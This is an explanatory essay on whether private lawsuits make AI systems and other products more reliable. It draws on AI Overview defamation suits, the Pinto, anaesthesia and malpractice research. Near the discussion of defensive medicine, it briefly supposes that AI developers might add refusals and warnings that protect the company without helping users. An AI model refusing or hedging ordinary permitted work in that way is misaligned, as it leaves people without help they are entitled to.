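# Private lawsuits and the reliability of AI systems

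## How a private lawsuit can change a product

In a private lawsuit over an AI error, a person or company harmed by an AI system asks a court to make the business responsible pay money or to issue an order against it. The defendant may be the developer, which builds the system, or the deployer, which offers it to its own customers. Most of these suits rest on tort law, which lets injured people sue for civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation. Others rest on intellectual property or consumer-protection statutes. Many of the disputed errors are hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system invents and presents as fact.

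A company that expects to pay for its errors has a reason to make fewer of them, so the threat of lawsuits can work like regulation. Some scholars prefer it to rules written by agencies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general-purpose law, including tort law, can govern AI without new statutes, because judges adapt it case by case while legislators have to guess where a technology is going. Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, made the related point about ordinary goods that courts respond to actual injuries, whereas regulators respond to breaches of orders that may not have hurt anyone. Both arguments assume that companies respond to lawsuits by making better products, but companies could also respond by printing a notice that the output may be wrong.

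### A false statement about a solar company

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, found a false statement about their company in an AI Overview, a summary that Google's Gemini model writes at the top of search results. It described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses in 2022, but not Wolf River Electric. According to the company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), Google cited four web pages for the claim, two of which never mention the company. Other searches produced different versions, one that dated the lawsuit to March 2024 and one that described court judgments returning more than $300,000 to consumers.

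Customers believed the false claims. One cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025, even though the chief executive had explained that the claims were untrue. According to *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star, the executives tried Google's tools for correcting results without success and sued that month.

Before the suit, Google had little commercial reason to act. The error did not hurt the people who ran the searches, and they could not tell that it was an error. According to Hylton, markets regulate products badly when their usefulness is visible and their risks are hidden. The economists Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), doubt that liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products, but they make an exception for harm to strangers. The fear of losing business can deter a firm from injuring its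 own customers, but not from injuring strangers such as Wolf River.

Google, or any company in its position, can respond to such a complaint in four ways:

- A design change lowers the rate of harmful errors across the system's use. Google could, for example, make the system check that a cited page names the company before it displays a sentence about that company's legal troubles.
- An output patch blocks or corrects one name, topic or complaint and leaves the general error rate as it was.
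- A disclaimer is a notice or contract term to the effect that the output may be wrong. The system stays the same.
- Withdrawal means removing a feature, or closing it to some users, instead of repairing it. Google could stop showing AI Overviews for searches that combine a company's name with the word "lawsuit".

A patch and a design change can look identical to the victim, since the falsehood disappears in both cases. A Google spokesman told the New York Times that "we acted quickly to fix it", yet in November 2025, The Star reported that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still returned the false claim that the attorney general had sued. That is roughly what one would expect if Google had corrected the results for some wordings of the search and missed others. Some of the summaries included the disclaimer "Generative AI is experimental", but users saw it only if they clicked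 "Show more", according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Wolf River objected that the disclaimer gave readers no hint that the text might be untrue.

### What the plaintiff must prove

Wolf River brought three counts of defamation against Google, a fourth count under Minnesota's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and a fifth seeking a declaration that Google must remove the statements. The claims a plaintiff chooses affect which repairs to the product are worth making.

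Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) listed what a plaintiff must allege under that state's law: that the defendant published a defamatory statement to a third party, that the statement was about the plaintiff, that the third party understood it to be defamatory, and that it injured the plaintiff. For some categories of statement (defamation *per se*), the plaintiff need not prove a specific financial loss. The plaintiff must also prove fault. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private plaintiff, as Wolf River probably is, has to prove only negligence. The usual remedy is money, but a court may also order the defendant to take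 down statements the court has found to be false.

These fault standards encourage different fixes. Actual malice depends on what a company knew about a particular statement, so the company's legal risk rises sharply once the victim complains, and the easy protection is to block that person's name quickly. Under negligence, the plaintiff can ask how carefully the company built and tested the system, which makes the general error rate relevant. Other things being equal, a famous plaintiff's suit is therefore more likely to lead to a patch, while a small business's suit has a somewhat better chance of changing the system's design.

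Negligence is also a claim in its own right, for physical injury above all. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it and thereby caused a loss, and the court can award damages for that loss. The best-known yardstick for reasonable care comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether the owner of a barge should have kept an attendant aboard (*United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*). Write *B* for the burden of a precaution, *P* for the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and *L* for the size of that harm. Care is due when

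$$B < P \times L$$

A company is negligent if it skips a $10,000 precaution that would remove a 1% chance of a $5 million loss, because the precaution costs far less than the $50,000 in expected harm it would prevent.

Product liability law holds sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. It often imposes strict liability, which means the plaintiff does not have to prove that the seller was careless. The plaintiff must still prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, and the court can then award damages. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in how a single unit was made. This concept fits software poorly because every user gets the same copy, so plaintiffs in AI cases mostly allege a design defect or a failure to warn.

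For design defects, Hylton describes two tests. Under the risk-utility test the court weighs the added risk of a design against its added usefulness, commonly by comparison with a feasible safer alternative. Under the consumer-expectations test it asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-utility test is the more interesting one for AI, since the plaintiff more or less has to name the repair that the company should have made. For failure to warn, the plaintiff must prove that the seller left out a warning that it ought to have given, and that the warning would have prevented the injury. Hylton treats this as a species of negligence. A seller can meet it with a better notice on an unchanged system, so this is the claim that most directly rewards a disclaimer. (A specific warning that users heed can of course reduce harm. "AI may make mistakes"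 is not very specific.)

Hylton points out that strict liability and negligence give companies about the same incentive to take care, even though strict liability sounds much tougher. Under strict liability, a company pays for every accident, so it will buy any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents. Under negligence, it pays only when it has been careless, so it will buy the same precautions to avoid liability. This equivalence assumes that courts make no mistakes and that lawsuits cost nothing, and neither is true. With AI, the practical difference may be that a plaintiff claiming negligence has to examine how the company worked to prove it was careless.

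Whether a chatbot counts as a product is still disputed in the United States. *AI Product Liability* (K&L Gates, 2026) reports that plaintiffs now focus their complaints on guardrails, default settings and marketing, partly to avoid arguments about free speech. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. None of this would have helped Wolf River much, because product liability covers harm to people and property, and the company lost reputation and sales.

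Consumer-protection statutes prohibit false or misleading statements in trade. Requirements vary by state, but the plaintiff must usually prove a misleading representation and some resulting loss or likelihood of harm, often without having to prove intent. Many of these laws let courts order refunds or damages, and courts can also issue injunctions, which are orders to do something or to stop doing it. Wolf River Electric asked for an injunction and its legal fees under the Minnesota act, and for more than $50,000 on each defamation count. It did not ask the court to make Google's summaries more accurate in general. This is typical of private suits, in which the plaintiff wants its own harm repaired. An award of money also lets the defendant choose how to fix the problem.

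### From complaint to judgment

A company may first change something when it receives a complaint, because it then knows about the error and cannot plead ignorance later. Starbuck complained to Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, wrote twice to its legal department in the summer of 2025, and sued that October over 22 statements, all of which he dated to after those letters. Another plaintiff, James Keene, alleges that AI Overviews kept describing him as a convicted murderer long after he had told Google that this was false, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). If these allegations are true, telling Google about the errors did not by itself lead to even a reliable patch.

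Next the defendant tries to end the case cheaply. Google moved Wolf River's suit to federal court, where judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The 30 days had started with a letter in which Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. By June 2025 its estimate was $110 million to $210 million.

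Online services have also long been able to get lawsuits dismissed early under Section 230, the US statute that shields them from liability for content supplied by others. The statute does not fit well when the service's own model generated the content. For this reason, Wolf River alleged that Google had created the statements itself. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh also argues in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that the statute does not protect AI-generated content.

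A motion to dismiss tests only whether the alleged facts, if true, could support a claim. It protects defendants more in federal court, where a claim must be plausible, than in Delaware, where success need only be possible, as Adams explained when refusing to dismiss Starbuck's case. The ruling did not decide whether Google was liable, but it allowed the case to proceed to discovery, when each side in a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge would not discard one of the theories before discovery.

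Discovery may put the strongest pressure on design. Starbuck alleged that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him, a number that came from Google's own chatbot. Google reasonably called that source unreliable. Its internal records would be better evidence, but a plaintiff can normally get such records, including test results and error reports, only through discovery. A document showing that engineers measured an error rate and proposed an affordable repair that management rejected would seriously weaken a company's defense under Hand's test. K&L Gates expects testing records and change histories to shape settlements, and advises companies to document their safety trade-offs as they make them. The prospect of handing over files could lead a company to test more and repair the faults it finds. It could also lead a company to keep fewer records, though that would make it harder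 to show that it was careful.

Most defendants who fear a verdict settle. Nina Brown, who specialises in media law at Syracuse University, told the New York Times that she expected few if any AI defamation cases to reach trial, because companies would pay to avoid a verdict that invited others to sue. Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck in August 2025 without formally answering the complaint, and took him on as an adviser on its AI. A settlement can thus include terms that no court would have ordered. It also keeps the files closed and the terms mostly secret, and it distorts the public record, because the cases that reach judgment will tend to be those the defendant expected to win.

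A judgment has effects beyond the case itself because other plaintiffs can cite it. According to ASIS International (2026), two publishers in Munich sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely connected them with fraudulent schemes and stayed up even after a cease-and-desist letter. The court held Google liable. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported that Google said it would appeal. An appeal delays the point at which a company has to treat the rule as settled.

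### What errors cost the company

A company that looks only at money can put these stages into one formula:

expected cost = number of errors × chance of suit × (defence cost + chance of losing × damages)

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI system makes 1,000 damaging errors a year and 2% of them lead to a lawsuit, so the company faces 20 suits. Each suit costs $300,000 to defend and carries a 30% chance of losing $500,000, so its expected cost is $300,000 + 0.3 × $500,000 = $450,000. The expected cost of all 20 is $9 million. Halving the errors would prevent ten suits and save an expected $4.5 million a year, so the company should do it if it costs $4 million a year.

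Now suppose that courts accept a disclaimer that costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of losing from 30% to 5%. The expected cost of a suit falls to $325,000 and the total to $6.5 million. Halving the errors now saves only $3.25 million, so the $4 million repair is no longer worth its cost.

| Company's choice | Expected cost of suits | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $9.0 million | $0 | $9.0 million |
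| Halve the errors | $4.5 million | $4.0 million | $8.5 million |
| Add the disclaimer | $6.5 million | $0.1 million | $6.6 million |
| Do both | $3.25 million | $4.1 million | $7.35 million |

The company adds the disclaimer and keeps making 1,000 damaging errors a year. With these numbers, the repair saves money only if the chance of losing is above 20%, so whether anyone improves the system can depend on how much weight judges give to disclaimers (see the chapter on defamation). If the $4 million were a one-time cost, the repair would pay for itself in the second year even with the disclaimer.

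Two thirds of the original $9 million is defence cost, so a company that never lost a case would still spend $6 million a year. Courts can therefore remove most of the pressure on the company by dismissing weak cases at the start instead of letting them go to discovery.

The number of errors and the chance of a suit also enter the formula in the same way. If a complaints desk patches each victim's name within a day, and so persuades half of the would-be plaintiffs not to sue, that saves the same $4.5 million as halving the errors and is probably much cheaper. A purely financial response to lawsuits could therefore easily consist of patches and disclaimers that leave the error rate unchanged.

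Hand's test gives a different answer because it counts harm to everyone, including the 98% of victims who never sue. Halving the errors prevents 500 of them for $4 million, or $8,000 each. If the average error causes more than $8,000 in damage, reasonable care requires the repair. The disclaimer doesn't change this calculation unless readers notice it and stop believing the false statements. So a company can be negligent by Hand's standard and still save money by not fixing the system, because so few victims sue.

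Polinsky and Shavell object more generally that lawsuits should be credited only with the safety they add beyond what customers and regulators would have obtained anyway. They also point out that for every dollar that reaches a victim of a product accident, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. The ratio is worse for the invented company, which spends $6 million on its own lawyers when the expected payment to plaintiffs is $3 million. Hylton accepts that litigation is expensive but concludes that product liability probably improves welfare, mainly because the market does not correct for hidden risks. As Hylton says, theory cannot settle the disagreement, and the record of cars and anaesthesia offers better evidence.

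The formula omits insurance, which can shift part of the cost to someone else. It also relies on averages, which hide the rare enormous claim. A 30% chance of losing $110 million, the low end of Wolf River's estimate, would be an expected loss of $33 million, more than three times the yearly total in the example. A court may award much less than a plaintiff demands, but a company that worries about one ruinous verdict may repair its system or withdraw a feature even when the average case would not justify it.

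### Telling whether the lawsuit did it

Showing that a lawsuit improved a product requires knowing what changed, when it changed, and whether it would have changed without the suit.

The answer to the first question should be one of the four responses, and a company's own description of its response is weak evidence. In Canada, the musician Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely linked him to criminal offences. Search Engine Journal reports that the summary no longer appears and that Google uses such cases to improve its systems. The summary's removal shows that Google made at least a patch. To show a design change, someone would have to measure errors about people who never complained.

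A lawsuit did not cause a change that the company made before anyone threatened to sue. But a change that came after a lawsuit may have had another cause. AI developers replace their models every few months, so some improvement will soon follow almost any lawsuit, and customers who dislike wrong answers are pressing for the same improvement. In Wolf River, it is hard to tell whether the lawsuit caused even the patch for the specific false text. The company had used Google's correction tools before it sued, Google says it made the repair when it learned of the problem, and some of the false text was still appearing eight months after the complaint.

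The most useful evidence on whether a lawsuit caused a product change is a comparison with competitors. If a competitor that nobody had sued made the same change in the same month, the lawsuit probably made little difference. If only the defendant made a change, and only to the disputed feature, the lawsuit is much more likely to have been the cause. An internal memo that gives the lawsuit as the reason would be even better evidence, but outsiders rarely see one unless the case reaches discovery.

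## Cars and anaesthesia: what lawsuits changed

Defenders of private lawsuits often cite cars and anaesthesia. Both became much safer in years when injured people were suing over them, and enough records exist to date most of the changes. These were design changes, so they also protected people who never sued. It is harder to establish whether the lawsuits caused them.

### A duty to design for crashes

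Until the late 1960s, American carmakers had a good chance of escaping liability for injuries in a crash that the car itself had not caused. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering column back into his head. He argued that the column's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. General Motors answered that cars are not made for colliding, so it had no duty to design for collisions. A federal appeals court had accepted that argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), but another, the Eighth Circuit, rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The judges reasoned that crashes are a foreseeable result of putting cars on the road, so a carmaker must take reasonable care to protect the people inside during a crash. It does not have to build a crash-proof car, and it is liable only for the extra injury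 that its design caused.

Most American courts adopted this rule over roughly the next decade, and plaintiffs used it to challenge fuel tanks, roofs, seat belts and door latches. Safer steering columns came before the ruling, so any safety gains from *Larsen* would have come in later designs. General Motors had already fitted collapsible columns to its 1967 models, and a federal standard required protection of this kind from January 1968, two months before the ruling. Congress had set up federal car-safety regulation in 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* embarrassed the industry.

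### The Ford Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, aiming for a car that would weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes a rushed project in which styling came before engineering. European and Japanese makers of small cars preferred to put the fuel tank above the rear axle. The Pinto's styling meant the tank had to go behind the axle, with 9 or 10 inches of crushable space, less than in any other American car. The bumper was little more than a chrome strip, and a collision could push the tank forward onto a row of exposed bolt heads.

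Ford's own crash tests exposed the problem. At 21 miles per hour, a crash into a fixed barrier tore the filler neck from the tank of a production Pinto, and a bolt head punctured the tank. In at least one test, fuel ran into the driver's compartment through split seams. Ford also tested repairs that worked, including a rubber bladder inside the tank and two reinforcing side members. A package of a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would have cost $15.30 per car. It would have kept the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car the size of a Ford Galaxie. (The court was reviewing a verdict, so it read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favor.)

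In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. A jury later awarded Gray's family $559,680 and Grimshaw $2,516,000 in compensation. It also awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The trial judge gave him a choice between $3.5 million in punitive damages and a new trial, and he accepted the smaller award.

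| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1970 | The Pinto goes on sale. A Ford design report discusses a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks in rear impacts and says the Pinto will have the most difficulty meeting it. |
| April 1971 | Ford managers discuss how much money they would save by deferring repairs to fuel systems. |
| May 1972 | The Gray and Grimshaw crash |
| September 1976 | A federal rear-impact standard takes effect for 1977 models, and Ford changes the Pinto to meet it. |
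| August–September 1977 | Mother Jones magazine publishes its exposé, and the federal car-safety agency opens an investigation. |
| February 1978 | The jury returns the $125 million punitive award. |
| May 1978 | The agency makes an initial finding that the fuel system is defective. |
| June 1978 | Ford recalls about 1.5 million older Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats to fit a shield and a better filler pipe. |
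| May 1981 | The appeals court upholds the reduced award. |

Ford changed the 1977 model before the verdict, under a standard that applied to every carmaker, including those nobody had sued over fuel tanks. This suggests that the regulator prompted the change. But the regulator was slow. The original proposal would have applied to 1972 cars, and Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of lobbying against such a standard for more than eight years.

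Litigation is more likely to have influenced the recall, because the recall covered older cars that the new standard did not reach. But it came four months after the verdict and one month after the agency's finding, during a national scandal. John Graham, a policy analyst who studied the Pinto and four other car-safety disputes, concluded that Ford had responded mainly to bad publicity and regulators. As Polinsky and Shavell report, Graham noted that modifying the old cars could have looked like an admission of guilt and increased Ford's liability. A company that cared only about lawsuits might have left them alone. Graham did not find that liability was necessary for the repair in any of the five disputes, though he thought it had sometimes been sufficient or had made the repair happen sooner.

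Later research also weakened the popular story. Mother Jones put the toll at 500 burn deaths "by conservative estimates". In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz put the number of deaths in rear-end fires at 27. The trade publication WardsAuto reports that Schwartz also found the Pinto's overall death rate to be similar to that of rival small cars. Schwartz accepted that the Pinto did worse than its rivals in rear-end fires.

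Schwartz also objected to how people used a Ford memo that weighed deaths against dollars. Ford had prepared the memo for the federal regulator, and it dealt with fires after rollovers in cars and light trucks generally, not with rear-end collisions in Pintos or the cost of settling lawsuits. Ford assumed that an $11 repair to each of 12.5 million vehicles would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burns. It valued a death at $200,000, the regulator's figure, and concluded that the $137 million cost outweighed the $49.5 million in benefits.

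Whether the Pinto's $15.30 package passes Hand's test depends heavily on which death count is used. Ford built about 2.4 million Pintos for the model years 1971 to 1976, so the package would have cost about $36 million. That comes to $1.3 million per death if it would have prevented 27 deaths, and about $73,000 if it would have prevented 500. At the agency's value of $200,000 per life, the package fails with the low count and passes easily with the high one. This calculation is rough because it ignores survivors with terrible burns, such as Grimshaw, and a high enough value per life would also reverse the low-count result. Still, the evidence that Ford was negligent is less overwhelming than the legend suggests.

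The verdict may have discouraged companies from recording their risk analyses. The economist Viscusi argues that juries punish companies for having analyzed a risk at all. In one case a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan door latch. The company had calculated that a new design would cost $100,000 in retooling and 50 cents per vehicle, and the plaintiff's lawyers presented the calculation itself as wrongdoing. In an experiment, mock jurors imposed punitive damages on a company even though it had followed the federal agency's method and valued lives as highly as the agency did. Managers who expect that reaction have a reason not to write down an error rate or the cost of reducing it.

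### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in American medicine. They made up roughly 3% of insured doctors but accounted for more than a tenth of insurers' payouts, because a failed anaesthetic often kills the patient or causes brain damage. In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting closed claims, which are malpractice claims that an insurer has finished handling. Volunteer anaesthetists read the insurers' files, which contained medical records, expert opinions and the sums paid, and recorded what had gone wrong in each case.

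Robert Caplan and colleagues reported in 1990 that about a third of the first 1,541 claims (522) involved breathing problems. In 85% of those, the patient had died or suffered brain damage. Three problems accounted for about three quarters of them: too little air reaching the lungs, a breathing tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe, and difficulty placing the tube. An anaesthetist could miss the first two until the patient's heart began to fail. Two machines could give earlier warning. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, so it can reveal a misplaced tube within a few breaths. In another analysis of the claims, reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented nearly a third of all the injuries, and that the preventable ones had cost insurers about eleven times as much as the rest.

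Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1985, after a committee studied claims from the hospitals' own insurer. The American Society of Anesthesiologists followed in October 1986. Its standards required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout and to keep checking the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. The society required pulse oximetry from 1990 and soon afterwards added a carbon dioxide test to check that the breathing tube was correctly placed. These were design changes, since they applied to every operation.

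The US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* (1999) put deaths from anaesthesia at about 1 in 5,000 operations in the early 1980s and 1 in 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s, a 40- to 60-fold drop. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2005 that anaesthetists were paying less for malpractice insurance than 20 years earlier, after adjusting for inflation. Premiums normally depend on expected claims, so insurers evidently thought the risk had fallen.

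The size of the improvement is uncertain, however. Robert Lagasse reviewed the published death rates in 2002 and argued that the well-known figures compared different kinds of patients and used different definitions of an anaesthetic death. His own estimate for two American hospital networks was about 1 death in 13,000 operations. The new monitors may also have contributed less than is usually claimed. A Danish-led trial randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without pulse oximetry. The oximeters detected far more episodes of low oxygen, but the researchers found no clear difference in complications or deaths, though even a trial of that size would probably miss an effect on very rare deaths. The closed-claims researchers themselves, Frederick Cheney and colleagues, reported in 2006 that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had fallen steadily from 1975 to 2000,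 and that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the monitors.

Other pressures pushed in the same direction. Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer in Boston, published a study of preventable anaesthetic mishaps in 1978, based on interviews with staff. In 1982 an ABC television program reported that thousands of patients a year were dying or suffering brain damage under anaesthesia. Usable pulse oximeters reached operating rooms at about the same time. The best-known closed-claims papers appeared after the 1986 standards, so they may have supported later requirements but could not have influenced the original decision.

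Even so, the case that litigation helped is stronger for anaesthesia than for the Pinto. High premiums gave the whole profession a reason to look for ways to make anaesthesia safer, including the great majority of anaesthetists who were not being sued. Reviewers could then learn from the claims files what needed fixing, even though most claims had ended in private settlements, because the insurers let them read the files. No single verdict was decisive. The money mattered mostly because it pushed the profession to study its errors. If nobody had pooled the files, the same premiums could easily have led only to longer consent forms.

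### Do lawsuits make products safer in general?

People remember the histories of cars and anaesthesia because the products improved, so the two are a biased sample. Polinsky and Shavell looked instead at industry-wide statistics and found no measurable safety gain from lawsuits in any of the three widely sold products that researchers had studied.

Manufacturers of small private aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates had been falling for decades, but they fell more slowly after courts adopted strict liability. In Graham's regression on car deaths from 1950 to 1988, liability had essentially no effect. Lawsuits over the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, while the vaccine stayed the same.

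Long-run trends also fit poorly with the idea that lawsuits explain most of the improvement in road safety. According to Viscusi, American road deaths fell from 21.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008, and accident rates did not change in any obvious way when liability costs surged.

The legal system is also an expensive way to get whatever safety it provides. Polinsky and Shavell compare it to a cash machine that charges a $100 fee to withdraw $100. One national survey they cite found that victims receive 46 cents of every dollar defendants pay, or about $1.17 in expenses for each dollar received. Estimates for asbestos cases were lower, at 37 to 42 cents. A study of Texas cases found that victims received 57 cents, or about 75 cents in expenses for each dollar received, so expenses exceed what victims receive in most of their sources but not all.

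They make the exception for harm to strangers because such harm rarely reduces a firm's sales. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the studies do not test the claim. The car, aircraft and vaccine researchers asked whether strict liability makes products safer than the older rules of negligence and warranty did. None of them compared liability with no liability. This is a serious objection, especially since strict liability and negligence should in theory give companies about the same incentives, as Hylton points out. A finding that one worked no better than the other is weak evidence about what would happen if people harmed by a product could not sue under either.

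They had further objections of varying strength:

- Aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. A plane that tends to crash is useless to its buyer, and biology leaves a vaccine maker few alternative designs.
- Polinsky and Shavell demand strong evidence from liability but accept weaker evidence for markets and regulators. Defective Firestone tires, for example, probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall.
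- Lawsuits, news coverage and regulation feed each other. A lawsuit can uncover the documents behind a news story, and the story can prompt an investigation, so a calculation that removes lawsuits and leaves the other two unchanged will understate their effect.
- Even if lawsuits and regulation did duplicate each other, that would be as good a reason to cut back regulation as to cut back lawsuits.

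They also cite interviews by George Eads and Peter Reuter (1983), in which executives of large firms described liability as a stronger influence on design than either regulation or reputation. The same executives often could not tell what the verdicts wanted them to change. (Executives' accounts of their own motives are not very strong evidence, but here they had no obvious reason to flatter the courts.)

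In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell stood by their position that the benefits of product liability are probably smaller than its costs for many products. This is a weaker claim than saying that lawsuits achieve nothing, and in their original article they said they were not calling for immediate legal change.

The statistics may also be too coarse to show when lawsuits made cars safer. More than 40,000 people a year died on American roads in the 1970s. Schwartz's 27 Pinto deaths would be less than 0.1% of that total even if they had all happened in one year, so a regression on national road deaths could not have detected even a perfect repair of the Pinto. Graham's data are hard to reconcile with a large effect of lawsuits on car safety, but they are consistent with many small effects.

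### What happens when victims can collect less

The effect of lawsuits is easier to test cleanly in medicine, because many US states have capped what malpractice victims can collect. Some caps apply to awards for pain and suffering, some to punitive damages, and some to the total. If the fear of lawsuits makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a state adopts a cap. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) surveys reviews of studies on this question and of similar work on other kinds of harm.

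Care mostly did not get measurably worse under caps on damages. Of eight studies of caps on pain-and-suffering awards, six found no association with outcomes such as deaths in hospital, avoidable admissions or injuries at birth. Seven studies of caps on punitive damages found almost no effect, except that one recorded less injury to mothers in childbirth. Of six studies of caps on total damages, five found no effect and one found fewer deaths among bladder cancer patients. The few effects in these last two groups count against deterrence, since patients did slightly better where damages were capped.

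The survey misreports one of the two exceptions in the first group. According to the survey, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) found 6% fewer preventable complications of labor after caps. In fact, they reported that caps increased complications, which is evidence that liability protects patients. They also found that complications were reduced by a different reform, which stopped plaintiffs from collecting a whole award from whichever defendant had the most money. This tied each doctor's liability more closely to that doctor's own conduct.

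Later work has added evidence for deterrence. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. They compared rates of preventable harm in hospitals, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery, with rates in states whose law had not changed. Safety in the five states got gradually worse. A slow decline is plausible, because a hospital that worries less about lawsuits would probably make small cuts first, such as putting off replacing safety staff who leave or skipping the next round of training. Studies that look only at the first year or two after a cap could easily miss this. Still, five states are a small sample, and other things changed there over the same period.

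Research on car insurance is similarly divided. Some states and countries replaced many lawsuits between drivers with no-fault insurance, under which victims claim from an insurer no matter who caused the crash. Six studies found that fatal accidents then rose, by 2% to 15%, and five found no change. The survey's clearest support for deterrence comes from research on company directors. Those insured against shareholder suits took more risks, such as by overpaying for other companies. For the other fields, van Rooij and Brownlee conclude that "we do not know" whether liability deters.

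Even if liability can deter in principle, there are good reasons to expect its effects in medicine to be weak. Only 2% to 3% of patients injured by negligence ever file a claim (about the same as the 2% in the invented AI company's case), and only half of those who file receive money. An insurer usually pays, so the doctor loses time and reputation but little money. A cap on damages then changes only the size of some awards. Research on crime suggests that people respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and that punishment starts to deter only when its probability reaches about 25% to 40%. In a laboratory game that van Rooij and Brownlee describe, compensation kept players cooperating only when claims were very likely to succeed or when the payment was three times the harm.

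Insurance weakens the pressure that lawsuits put on a company if the insurer only spreads the cost of the company's errors, but an insurer that studies errors can improve safety more than lawsuits alone would. Anaesthetists' insurers opened their files and helped to find the faults. The insurers of company directors charged higher premiums for riskier companies but did little to monitor them.

### Defensive medicine and lost products

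Lawsuits can change behavior without improving it. One example is defensive medicine, the tests, referrals and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that a 2019 review of 37 studies linked caps on pain-and-suffering awards to less defensive medicine, more doctors and lower health spending, though earlier reviews found more mixed results. Fear of lawsuits also seems only loosely related to the law. Doctors in Texas feared liability much more than doctors in Denmark and practiced more defensive medicine, but knew less about the legal rules.

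The best evidence on defensive medicine comes from the US military, which also provides the no-liability comparison that Goldberg and Zipursky found missing. Soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their families could sue over care in the same hospitals. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) compared the two groups and used the closure of base hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care, to separate the effect of legal immunity from other differences. Immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They called the evidence suggestive. If it is right, the threat of lawsuits led to much more testing but little or no extra safety. An AI developer could respond to that threat in a similar way, by adding refusals and warnings that protect the company without helping anyone else.

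Liability costs that were very large relative to sales contributed to the collapse of small-aircraft manufacturing, along with recession and a glut of used planes. Polinsky and Shavell report that liability cost the industry about $17,000 per crash death in 1977 and about $223,600 in 1985. Annual production of light aircraft fell from 13,000 to below 1,000. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. Piper, which had to cover claims on tens of thousands of old planes from the sale of a few new ones, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1991. Polinsky and Shavell also cite a study by Randy Nelson and James Drews (2008), which found that strict liability had made flying more dangerous because the high price of new planes kept pilots in older ones.

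In 1994, Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna then returned to the market. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared planes on either side of the age limit and found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14% once a plane's manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners flew less at night, retired some old planes and took more precautions. The simple theory of deterrence predicts nearly the opposite. Accidents fell because the pilot, who could no longer count on suing, controlled more of the remaining risk than the manufacturer did.

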